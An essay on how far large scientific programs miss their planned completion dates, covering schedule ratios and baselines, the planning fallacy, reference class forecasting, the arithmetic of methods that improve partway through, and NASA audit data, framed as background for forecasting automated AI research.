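# How early or late large scientific research programs finish, and what that implies for forecasts of automated AI research

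## Measuring schedule error and choosing a reference class

Large scientific research programs usually announce a target date for reaching their goal, such as a working telescope, a complete genome sequence or a fusion reactor that yields more energy than it consumes. Most miss the date, some by many years, and a few beat it. A program's schedule error is the difference between the time its plan allowed and the time the work took. Auditors and academics have measured these errors for decades, and psychologists have studied why people who know that earlier projects ran late still expect their own to finish on time.

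Developers and forecasters give dates for automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do AI research and development without human researchers. Such a date amounts to a schedule for a research program, so we can check it against the record of earlier programs. The check works only if we define lateness the same way in every case and the earlier programs resemble the new one in the ways that affect how long it takes.

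### The schedule ratio and its baseline

The schedule ratio is a project's actual duration divided by its planned duration. A ratio of 1.2 means the work took 20 percent longer than planned, and a ratio of 0.9 means it took 10 percent less time. Schedule growth is the ratio minus one, expressed as a percentage, so a ratio of 1.2 is schedule growth of 20 percent. Interpreting either figure requires knowing the baseline, which is the dated plan that the planned duration comes from.

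The managers of an invented observatory start work in January 2010 and plan to finish in January 2015, 60 months later. By January 2014 they clearly cannot meet that date, so the funders approve an official replacement plan, which project managers call a rebaseline, that ends in January 2018. The observatory opens in October 2017. The project took 93 months instead of the 60 originally planned, a schedule ratio of 1.55 and schedule growth of 55 percent. Measured against the new plan from January 2014, it took 45 months instead of 48, a ratio of 0.94, so the managers can truthfully report that it finished early.

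The Edinburgh tram's schedule error also depends on which plan it is measured against. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, the city council approved the line in December 2007 for opening in the summer of 2011, and it opened on May 31, 2014. That is about 77 months instead of 43, a ratio of 1.8. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives the opening date in the same business case as the first quarter of 2011, which raises the ratio to about 2.0. The Inquiry's *Introduction and Overview* describes an earlier council report, from September 2001, which said the first route could be running by 2009. Counting from that report to the end of 2009, the plan allowed 100 months, and the tram took 153. The delay is longer than against the 2007 plan, but the ratio falls to 1.5 because the planned duration is more than twice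 as long.

In November 2011 the Edinburgh tram project announced a new opening date in 2014. By autumn 2013, more than two years after the first trams should have run, the council was describing the work as on or ahead of its revised timetable (Transport Briefing, *Edinburgh Tram opening set*, 2013).

Cutting a project's scope also makes its schedule record look better. The council had approved a line from the airport to Newhaven, but the line that opened in 2014 ended at York Place. The remaining stretch was still at the business case stage in 2019, so the schedule ratio for the approved line is above 3.

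### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the standard account of why plans underestimate how long projects take. *Intuitive Prediction*, their 1977 report, published as an article in 1979, distinguishes singular information about a project, such as its parts, staff and likely obstacles, from distributional information about how similar projects turned out. Planners rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information even when they have it. As a result, people expect their own project to take less time than similar projects have taken, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy.

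Projects run late partly because the chance of at least one disturbance can be large even when each is unlikely. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. A plan with ten independent ways to slip, each with a probability of 10 percent, has only a 35 percent chance of meeting its date. People judge this combined risk badly, and adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes the estimate, because the new figure stays too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an external approach, in which the planner asks how long such projects usually take instead of imagining how the plan might fail.

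*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honors thesis. On average the students predicted they would hand it in after 33.9 days and took 55.5, a schedule ratio of about 1.6. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, still a week too short, and fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date.

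Students who expected to take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A group's forecasts can rank projects well even when nearly all of them are too early, and a correction based on past cases can remove that shared bias.

A second experiment covered ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Academic tasks took 10.7 days rather than the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 rather than 5.0, although the students had been at least 70 percent confident of finishing on time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers does not explain the error. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 71 percent of the students' remarks were about how they would carry out the task, 3 percent about what might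 go wrong, and 7 percent about their past experience.

In a fourth experiment, 123 students predicted when they would complete a short computer assignment. Students given no prompt expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Students who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished were nearly as optimistic. Only the third group, who had to write a scenario in which the new assignment went as their earlier ones had, predicted correctly on average, expecting 7.0 days and taking 7.0. Yet the typical error for one student, early or late, was 1.9 days in that group and 1.8 in the group without a prompt, so using past experience removed the average bias without reducing individual errors. A forecaster who corrects a single program's schedule using the record of similar programs should likewise expect a less biased central date with a wide range around it.

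These were small tasks, done mostly by one person and often with a deadline, so the numbers do not carry over to a space telescope, though the direction of the error probably does. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin found in 2005 that people make even more optimistic time estimates in groups than alone, according to the British Psychological Society, and groups plan all large programs. Promoters of large programs also have a motive that the students lacked. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who keeps a database of large projects, argues that promoters competing for public money understate costs on purpose. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he calls this strategic misrepresentation and treats it as a second cause alongside honest optimism, with more weight where political pressure is high. Forecasters do not need to separate the two causes, since the errors of past projects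 contain both. The distinction matters for improving plans, because a more accurate method will not help if promoters understate costs on purpose.

### Reference class forecasting

The external approach has since become a procedure called reference class forecasting, which corrects a plan using the errors of finished projects. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps, in which the forecaster picks a class of similar projects, collects the distribution of their errors, and places the new project in that distribution.

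Suppose the reference class is ten finished observatories with schedule ratios of 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.25, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 3.1. Half of them finished within 1.25 times their planned duration, and eight of the ten within 1.7 times. For a new observatory with a 60-month plan, the forecast is then 75 months at 50 percent confidence and 102 months at 80 percent. Which figure to use depends on how much harm a late finish would do. A funder with many projects can use the 50 percent figure, since early and late finishes partly offset each other, but a funder with only one project needs the 80 percent figure.

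Expressing errors as ratios makes it possible to compare different projects. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that projects in different technologies can be compared on the percentage by which each will exceed its budget, even though they seem too different to compare on cost. That percentage reflects how realistic the planners are, a trait that very different projects share.

Their own version of the correction leaves some room for knowledge of the particular case. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves toward the case-specific estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

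corrected estimate = class average + r × (specific estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates of this type and actual outcomes. If the class average is a schedule ratio of 1.5, the team believes it will finish on time (a ratio of 1.0), and r is 0.4, the corrected ratio is 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.3. If r is zero, the corrected ratio is the class average, whatever the team believes. The correction also narrows the range of likely outcomes only slightly. Under standard statistical assumptions, it multiplies the range's width by √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 when r is 0.4. Kahneman and Tversky presented this method as a suggestion for better practice, and nobody had yet tested it systematically.

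The first practical use of the method was a cost forecast for the Edinburgh tram. In October 2004 the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the plan for one of the proposed lines. The promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup used a reference class of 46 completed rail projects that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had assembled for the UK Department for Transport. Half of those projects had overrun by no more than 40 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 57 percent. Multiplying the base estimate by 1.40 and 1.57 gave £357 million at 50 percent confidence and £400 million at 80 percent, both above the promoters' total.

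By 2007 the promoters had gone back to forecasting from the project's own details. They listed the risks they could think of, gave each a probability and a size, and ran a simulation that combined them at random many times. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the resulting schedule risk at 90 percent confidence was 21 days. The tram opened about three years late. The fault lay in the forecast distribution rather than in bad luck. One project cannot refute a probability, but a forecast that puts nine outcomes in ten within three weeks leaves almost no room for a delay of three years.

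The rail class did better on cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's final overrun at 52 percent after inflation, between the 40 and 57 percent figures that Arup had used. That result deserves some caution, since Flyvbjerg built the class himself and the overrun is for a shortened line. The outside evidence on schedules then available would have greatly underestimated the delay. Official guidance drew on a review of British public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, and its highest correction to duration for unusual civil engineering works was 25 percent. Applied to the tram's 39-month construction program, that adds about ten months, which would have been a far better forecast than 21 days but still two years too short.

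### The reference class problem

Narrowing a reference class makes its members more like the case being forecast but leaves fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this trade-off with a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a novel. The author's earlier books are the closest comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. The class of all hardcover novels is large and has a well-known sales distribution, but much of the class is irrelevant to the new book. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might serve best. This is a sensible choice, but it rests on judgment because no formula determines which class to use.

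For the Edinburgh tram, the choice of reference class changed the cost allowance considerably. The promoters argued that trams were now routine and belonged with standard civil engineering, where the Mott MacDonald review allowed for cost overruns of up to 44 percent, rather than with unusual works, where the figure was 66 percent. The review's standard class consisted of three road projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier objected to the tiny sample and to the assumption that a tram carries the same risks as a road, when data on 46 rail projects were available. The promoters then cut the 44 percent to 24 percent, citing their risk management, which had not yet been tested in construction. A planner who can choose the class and then adjust the result can reintroduce all the optimism that the method was meant to remove.

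Similarity alone is a weak guide, however. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reported that the official inquiry recommended guidance on optimism specific to light rail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had advised against a class of only light-rail projects. Their data showed that light rail's overruns were statistically similar to those of other railways, so a narrower class would throw away useful information. Their approach is better because it gives projects with a shared label their own class only if their errors also differ from the rest. But it requires enough data to detect a difference. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had 63 light-rail projects. With five projects in each group, a statistical test will usually miss even a large difference, and the forecaster has to rely on judgment again.

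When a reference class is small, the forecast is least reliable at high confidence levels. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 projects. Even with 46, the correction for 90 percent confidence depends on the four or five worst cases, and three projects are too few to support one at all. Large research programs are seldom numerous enough to form such classes. Nobody could assemble a class of 63 flagship space telescopes, for example. Choosing a class is even harder when a program adopts a faster technique halfway through, because the forecaster must decide whether it still belongs with programs that kept their original method.

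### Programs that never finish

The ten invented observatories had all opened. Suppose the class had three more members, two that their funders canceled and one still under construction at more than 3.1 times its planned duration. None of the three has a final schedule ratio, so a table of completed projects omits them. With all thirteen counted, the multiple of planned duration within which half the class finished rises from 1.25 to 1.5. No multiple covers 80 percent of the class, because only ten of the thirteen, or 77 percent, have finished. A forecaster who overlooked the three would give 102 months as the 80 percent estimate for a 60-month plan, though the full class doesn't support any date at that confidence.

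The thesis experiment has the same gap, since its average of 55.5 days covers only the 33 students who finished. Four more had still not handed in a thesis two semesters after the survey, when the researchers stopped keeping records. Those four must have taken at least that long, roughly 240 days. If each is counted as 240 days, the average rises to about 75 days.

Kahneman encountered this problem while helping to write a high school curriculum in Israel, a story Flyvbjerg retells. The team expected to need between 18 and 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman's team carried on and finished eight years later. If the expert had considered only completed curricula, the forecast of seven to ten years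 would still have been right, but the team would have missed the more important fact that it had about a 40 percent chance of never finishing.

Recent programs distort an average most because only the fastest have finished. Among programs that began five years ago with ten-year plans, only those that finished in half the planned time or less have a final ratio. Funders also cancel programs for reasons unrelated to delay, so counting every cancellation as an extreme overrun would be wrong. It is safer to report the share of programs that never finished alongside the ratios of those that did.

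### Three kinds of goal

Programs vary in what counts as finished, and three kinds of goal differ so much that they should not share a reference class without good reason.

**Building a facility** means producing something already specified, such as a laboratory, a spacecraft or a tram line. The techniques mostly exist, and delay comes from parts depending on one another. In Edinburgh, the contractor had about 14 months to move pipes and cables out of the tram's path. The work was still incomplete in 2011, more than four years after the contract was signed, and one 700-metre stretch of street still had 302 unmoved pipes and cables. A facility is useless until every essential part works, so speeding up one part may not bring the opening forward.

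**Completing a known quantity of work** means repeating a task a countable number of times, such as reading the letters of a genome whose approximate length biologists know. The time left is roughly the amount remaining divided by the rate of work. Managers can see early whether they are behind, and a better method directly increases the rate. Of the three, this kind of goal has the clearest route to finishing early, provided the count covers all the work and the last units are no harder than the first.

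**Reaching a result nobody has yet reached** means curing a disease, proving an open conjecture or making a reactor perform as none has before. No one can say how much work remains, so spending half the budget does not imply that half the work is done. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no record of similar cases. Measuring percentage error instead of absolute time helps somewhat, because it allows comparison across the many fields in which researchers have met or missed dated promises. But a schedule ratio requires a finish date, and a result of this kind may be impossible or may arrive in a form the plan did not describe.

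Many programs combine building a facility, collecting a planned amount of data, and seeking a discovery. Physicists may complete a particle collider on schedule, record the planned number of collisions, and never find the particle they hoped for. A date for such a program could refer to any of the three, and each has its own reference class. Reference class forecasting developed through work on facilities. Flyvbjerg notes that most large projects are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, and that a suitable class is harder to find when the technology is new.

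## The mathematics of improving a method partway through

The effect of a better method on a schedule is easiest to see in a program with a known quantity of work. In the human genome project, for example, the cost of reading each letter of DNA fell while the work went on. A program whose method improves may still finish late, because the planners may already have counted on the improvement.

### Completion time when speed grows

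Call the amount of work W and the starting speed v. At constant speed the program takes W/v years. Suppose instead that speed grows continuously at a rate r (a growth rate here, not the correlation in Kahneman and Tversky's correction), so that after t years it is v·e^(rt). With r = 0.2, speed rises by about 22 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years. Adding up the speed over every moment until time T gives the work done by then:

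work done by time T = (v/r)(e^(rT) − 1)

The program finishes when this amount equals W. Solving for T gives the completion time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

T = (1/r) ln(1 + rW/v)

Suppose a program would take 15 years at constant speed, so that W/v is 15 years. If speed instead grows at r = 0.2, then rW/v is 3 and the program takes ln(4)/0.2, or 6.9 years, a schedule ratio of 0.46. Halfway through the 6.9 years, the speed has doubled but only a third of the work is done. A reviewer who projected the average pace up to that point would expect the whole program to take more than ten years.

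Few technologies improve that fast. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) estimated rates for 1,757 technologies from patent records rather than from measured performance. The average was 19 percent a year, but a few very fast technologies raised it, and more than 60 percent of the technologies improved by less than 12.5 percent a year. These estimates suggest that r = 0.1 is a more typical value. At that rate the 15-year plan takes 9.2 years.

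### Improvement that the plan already assumed

Consider a second program with a 15-year plan, whose authors assumed that speed would grow at r = 0.1. To fill 15 years at that growth rate, the program must contain 34.8 years of work at the starting speed. Its completion time depends on the growth that actually occurs:

| Actual growth rate r | Completion time (years) | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|
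| 0.2 | 10.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 20.2 | 1.34 |
| 0 | 34.8 | 2.32 |

With r = 0.05, the method improves throughout, and by the end the program is working 2.7 times as fast as at the start, but it still finishes five years late. A forecaster who knows only that a method is improving therefore cannot tell whether the program will finish early, because that depends on how the improvement compares with what the baseline assumed.

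Such a plan can also fail without warning. After 7.5 years the second program is on schedule with only 32 percent of its work done, because its planners expected the later years to be much more productive. If the method stops improving at that point, the program finishes after 18.7 years.

### Bottlenecks

The formula assumes that the better method speeds up all of the work. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the first plan, or 4.5 of its 15 years, is a final round of tests that cannot go any faster and has to follow the rest. The other 10.5 years of work takes 5.7 years at r = 0.2, so the total is 10.2 years instead of 6.9. The tests now take up 44 percent of the schedule, and no improvement to the other work can bring the total below 4.5 years.

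The order of the work also affects how long the program takes. If the 4.5 years come first, and other people keep improving the method in the meantime, the program begins the remaining work at 2.5 times the original speed and finishes after 7.6 years. If both parts can run at the same time, it finishes after 5.7 years.

Engineers know the general limit as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on computers with many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary use went on managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Even if designers of specialized machines cut that overhead to a half or, improbably, a third, what remained would hold the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl's article contained no equations, but the argument has a standard form. If a new method makes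 a share f of the work k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns AI in hardware design, illustrates this with assumed numbers. If engineers spend a fifth of their time generating a design, a tool that speeds up this step by a factor of 20 speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool by 1.25. The share of the job that is sped up grows if AI also speeds up specification, debugging or checking.

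*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the largest can take three months or more. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that extra AI agents cannot speed up the share of a job that is new enough to need human thought. Its simulations work out the consequences of that assumption but do not test it.

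Forecasters should be careful about treating a bottleneck as permanent. Amdahl pointed out that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another, although it was hard to foresee how. If nobody has found a way around a bottleneck, forecasters have good reason to expect a later date but only weak reason to rule out an earlier one.

### The cost of switching

New methods often arrive as a single change that takes time to install, test and learn. Suppose a program has R years of work left at its present speed, and a switch stops work for c years and then multiplies the speed by k. The remaining time becomes c + R/k instead of R, so the switch pays only if

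c < R(1 − 1/k)

A hypothetical sky survey is planned to take ten years and is on schedule after four, with six years of work left. A new camera would triple its speed but take two years to install, during which observations would stop. The remaining observations would then take two years, so the survey would finish in eight years overall, a schedule ratio of 0.8. Switching would save time as long as installation took less than four years. If only two years of work were left, installation would have to take less than 16 months, so the same camera would delay the finish.

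Doubt about whether the camera will work lowers the limit in proportion. If it has a 50 percent chance of working, and the astronomers must go back to the old one if it fails, the average gain with six years left is zero. The gain is also zero if the camera is certain to work but speeds up only half of the remaining observations.

Switching methods can save time and still leave a program late. Suppose the survey had gone badly and had 15 years of work left after its first four. With the camera, it would finish eight years sooner, in year 11, but still a year late. Programs with the most work left gain the most from switching, and many of those are already behind schedule. Programs that changed method could therefore finish late more often than average, even if every change saved time.

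### Goals that grow with capability

If a method becomes three times faster and the sponsors triple the remaining work, the finishing date does not move. Computer users often do something similar. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The work that had to run in sequence took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200. The reported speedups were higher because the researchers gave the larger machine larger problems. Gustafson observed that people with a faster computer usually add detail until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait, so it is more realistic to treat the running time as constant than the problem size.

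This makes good use of a computer, but it can prevent an early finish. Suppose that in the first 15-year plan, speed grows at r = 0.2 and the sponsors enlarge the goal at the same rate. The program never finishes, because each year's expansion applies to the entire goal, including the part already done. The work done never reaches more than a third of the goal. If the goal grows at half that rate, the program finishes after about 12 years, compared with 6.9 if the goal stays fixed.

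A single increase in the work at the start causes much less delay. At constant speed, doubling the work doubles the completion time from 15 years to 30. At r = 0.2, it raises the completion time from 6.9 years to 9.7, because the program does the extra work at the end, when it is fastest. Steady improvement therefore reduces the delay caused by underestimating the work, but only while the improvement continues.

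### When starting later finishes sooner

Some programs cannot change their equipment once they have begun. Their planners have to choose between starting now with the present method and waiting for a better one. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the answer for astronomers buying a computer. They assumed Moore's law in the form that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that needs N months on a present machine then finishes, after a wait of s months, at

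total time = s + N·2^(−s/18)

The total is smallest when s is 26 × ln(N/26), where 26 months is the time in which computing power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Any calculation shorter than 26 months should start at once. One that would take 41.2 months on today's machine should start a year later on a machine that can finish it in 26 months, which saves just over three months. For longer calculations the best wait is longer, but the run still takes 26 months.

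Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, the example starts with a ship that would need 12,000 years for the trip and assumes that speeds double every century. Travelers who leave too early will be overtaken by a later ship, but waiting too long means arriving after people who left sooner. The best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the voyage would take 145 years, according to the passage from Kennedy in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020).

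The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 probe in 2015 and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, Kennedy's voyagers would arrive in roughly 160 years instead of 780, and waiting would not be justified for a destination within about 22 years' travel. Heller did not claim that the trend would continue. Kennedy thought it irrational to delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate of growth. Heller, however, noted that the speed record jumps whenever a new technology arrives, and that the laser-driven probes proposed for about 2040 would reach their speed some 150 years earlier than the trend predicts.

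AI developers face the same choice when they begin a training run. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) showed that the best length for a run that must end by a fixed date is 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of whatever improves while the developer waits. The best length was 3.6 years when they counted only hardware improvements, and 1.2 years when they also counted better algorithms. Their research group, Epoch AI, later updated this to 8.6 months, using a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

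Upgrading along the way saves much more time than waiting for a better method. If the first 15-year program had to keep whatever method it started with, it would finish soonest at r = 0.2 by waiting 5.5 years and then working for five years at triple speed, for a total of 10.5 years. A program that starts now and adopts each improvement as it comes finishes in 6.9 years.

The wait calculation also assumes that someone else will improve the method. In 1982, a reader of Centauri Dreams ran a year-long computation that a cheap home computer could later finish in under two hours. The reader pointed out that waiting had worked only because other people kept buying and building slower machines. If a program is the main user of its method, postponing the work may postpone the improvement too.

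### How well improvement rates can be predicted

All of these results depend on r, which planners have to estimate in advance. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same waiting rule for computer simulations, adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how large the errors in such extrapolations are. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates by projecting the average rate of change over the previous five years up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

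Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never wear off. If the forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the trend. The formula matched the growth of the real errors well once Farmer and Lafond let shocks in neighboring years resemble each other. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, where they had less data, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

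Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing had both the fastest average improvement in the data and the largest variation from year to year. The programs with the most to gain from a better method are therefore also the ones whose finish dates are hardest to predict.

Their formula can be converted into a range of finishing dates. Suppose the unit cost of a method has fallen at r = 0.2 for five years, so a program with a fixed yearly budget has been speeding up at the same rate. For a technology with typical variation at that pace, the average rate over the next seven years will lie between about 0.07 and 0.33 roughly six times in ten. The first 15-year program then takes between 5.4 and 10.3 years. Relative to a plan that assumed 0.2, the schedule ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.5, because a shortfall in the rate delays the finish by more than an equal excess brings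 it forward. Even 16 years of past data would narrow the range of rates only to about 0.10 to 0.30, because most of the error comes from future shocks.

This range is probably too narrow for a planner with a new method. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using each one's full record, so they already knew, as a planner does not, that costs had fallen over the period as a whole. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on the amount produced were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on the passage of time, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

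### Conditions for an early finish

When a program changes its method once and does its work in sequence, a single sum shows whether it should finish early. Let E be the years already spent, R the years of work left at the old speed, c the cost of switching in years, and f the share of the remaining work that becomes k times faster. The program finishes early if

E + c + (1 − f)R + fR/k < planned duration

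Suppose that a program with a ten-year plan has spent four years and has eight years of work left, so it is on course to finish two years late. If switching to a new method takes one year and triples the speed of 70 percent of the remaining work, the program finishes in 9.3 years, which is early. If the method only doubles the speed, the total is 10.2 years. If it triples the speed but the sponsors respond by adding 20 percent to the remaining work, the total is 10.1 years. And if the original planners had expected the new method and promised to finish in eight years, 9.3 years would be late.

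When R is unknown, as it is for a cure or a proof, steady improvement in the method reduces how much that uncertainty affects the finish date. If a search might need anywhere from 15 to 150 years of work at its starting speed, then at r = 0.2 it takes between 6.9 and 17.2 years, so a tenfold range in the work becomes a 2.5-fold range in the time needed. This holds only if the result is possible and the faster method can reach it.

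## Audits of space missions, research facilities and other large projects

The database that Flyvbjerg has assembled over several decades is probably the largest collection of project outcomes. It covers more than 16,000 projects in over 20 fields and 136 countries, the oldest from 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. About 8.5 percent of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and fewer than 1 percent of all projects also delivered the benefits their promoters had promised.

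The 91.5 percent figure includes projects that overspent but finished on time, so it does not show how many finished late. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, reported a preliminary finding that dams took on average 45 percent longer than planned, measured from the decision to build until the dam began operating. Cost overruns are a rough guide to delay where nobody has published schedule data. Among major construction projects, cost overruns were about 4.6 percentage points higher for each extra year of building.

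The average cost overrun is a poor guide to a typical information technology project because a minority of projects go far over budget. In the 2023 data, 18 percent of these projects exceeded their budgets by more than 50 percent, and the average overrun in that group was 447 percent. That group alone adds about 80 percentage points to the average for the whole field. The size of these extreme overruns is also uncertain. In 2014 Flyvbjerg counted one in six information technology projects as extreme cases, nearly the same share, but put their average overrun at 200 percent. The definitions may differ, and a few very bad projects can change such an average greatly.

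### The dispute over how to measure overruns

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the transport data central to this work and called its findings myths. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). The original 2002 sample held 258 transport projects. Of these, 86 percent exceeded their budgets, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28 percent.

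Much of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time the authorities decide to build, while the critics prefer the budget in the construction contract, which usually comes later and is higher. Suppose a government approves a bridge at $100 million, signs contracts for $130 million and pays $143 million. The overrun is 43 percent by the first measure and 10 percent by the second. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept both measures as legitimate for different purposes. The contract budget shows whether builders keep to their contracts, and the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project had sound information. Forecasts based on the date a program announced at the outset need the earlier baseline and should allow for the larger errors that go with it.

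The critics also objected that the sample does not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg had said so in 2002, since the sample included every project with reliable data rather than a random selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the true record is therefore worse than the published one, because well-managed projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reason to withhold theirs. That is plausible, but the sample could also make the record look worse than it is, because scandalous overruns attract auditors who publish the figures. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right because much of the data came under nondisclosure agreements.

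Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects found overruns in 55 of them, even though it measured from the contract. The critics cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. But the institute had assumed no early overrun for the 68 percent of projects that lacked early cost data. Among 51 projects whose records its researchers collected by hand, 65 percent ran over, by an average of 52 percent. Most projects went over budget in all three samples, though the share ranged from 65 to 95 percent.

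In a second reply, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy as the explanation of overruns rests on methodological artifacts. For forecasting, the cause of overruns matters less than the choice of baseline.

### Three averages for NASA missions

Space missions resemble other research programs more closely than railways do, and several teams have measured how late NASA's missions ran. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) compared their results. Average schedule growth was 22 percent in a study of 40 missions, 36 percent in a study of 10 and 56 percent in a study of 25.

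The 40-mission study counted only growth beyond the reserves in each plan. If a team expects to need 50 months, adds five months of schedule reserve and takes 66, growth is 20 percent against the full 55 months but 32 percent against the team's own estimate. The 10-mission study was designed to measure how optimistic early conceptual designs are. Eight of its ten missions are also among the 40, so the gap between 22 and 36 percent is probably due more to the estimate used as the baseline than to the choice of missions, although those eight may have run later than the rest. The National Research Council found that cost growth is also generally larger when the first estimate is made earlier.

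The 25-mission figure differs mainly in its choice of missions. NASA presented it in November 2007, when most of the missions had not yet flown, so the schedule growth it includes for those still under construction is a forecast. The set included the James Webb Space Telescope and SOFIA, an airborne observatory that reached full operation only in 2014. Two other missions were cancelled.

In 2010 the National Research Council listed planned launch years for six missions in this set that had not yet launched. *NASA* (2026), an annual review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the actual years. The Mars Science Laboratory and a weather satellite launched in the planned year. The climate satellite Glory, the ocean satellite Aquarius and the four-spacecraft Magnetospheric Multiscale mission each launched a year later than planned, and Glory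 did not reach orbit. Webb launched in 2021 rather than 2014. The median delay was one year, and the average was higher, at 1.7 years, because Webb accounts for seven of the ten years of total delay.

Cost growth was just as concentrated. Of the 40 missions, 11 accounted for about 80 percent of the total growth in dollars, while 19 stayed within 15 percent of their budgets. Costs also grew late in development. In one study, they had risen by an average of 7 percent at the critical design review, when the design is supposed to be final, and by 28 percent at launch. Another study found that most schedule growth came after the start of integration and testing, when engineers first put the parts together. A mission that is on schedule when its design is complete has therefore not yet reached the stage where most delays occur.

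Missions that launch on time may have overspent or flown with unresolved problems, which schedule statistics don't show. Spacecraft can leave for Mars only about every 780 days, so a team that misses its window must wait more than two years. Two Mars missions and a comet mission, CONTOUR, had little or no schedule growth but large cost growth, presumably because their managers spent money to save time. Missions with fixed windows also failed more often, and the National Research Council noted that some flew before late problems were fully resolved. Four of the 40 missions failed, including CONTOUR and two Mars probes, but all four still count toward the 22 percent average.

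### NASA's major projects in 2026

GAO's July 2026 report gives original and latest dates for NASA projects costing more than $250 million. The table shows eight of them, with Roman's entry updated to reflect its launch in August. NASA set the replacement dates in rebaselines, except for Roman's, which it set in a replan, a lesser revision that updates the commitment without requiring a new baseline.

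| Project | Original date | Replacement date | Latest or actual date | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | May 2024 | April 2026, launched | 36 months late |
| NISAR radar satellite | September 2022 | October 2024 | July 2025, launched | 34 months late |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator | January 2022 | October 2024 | October 2025, first flight | 45 months late |
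| Solar Electric Propulsion | December 2024 | October 2028 | January 2029, expected | 49 months late |
| Commercial Crew, SpaceX | April 2017 | none | November 2020, certified | 43 months late |
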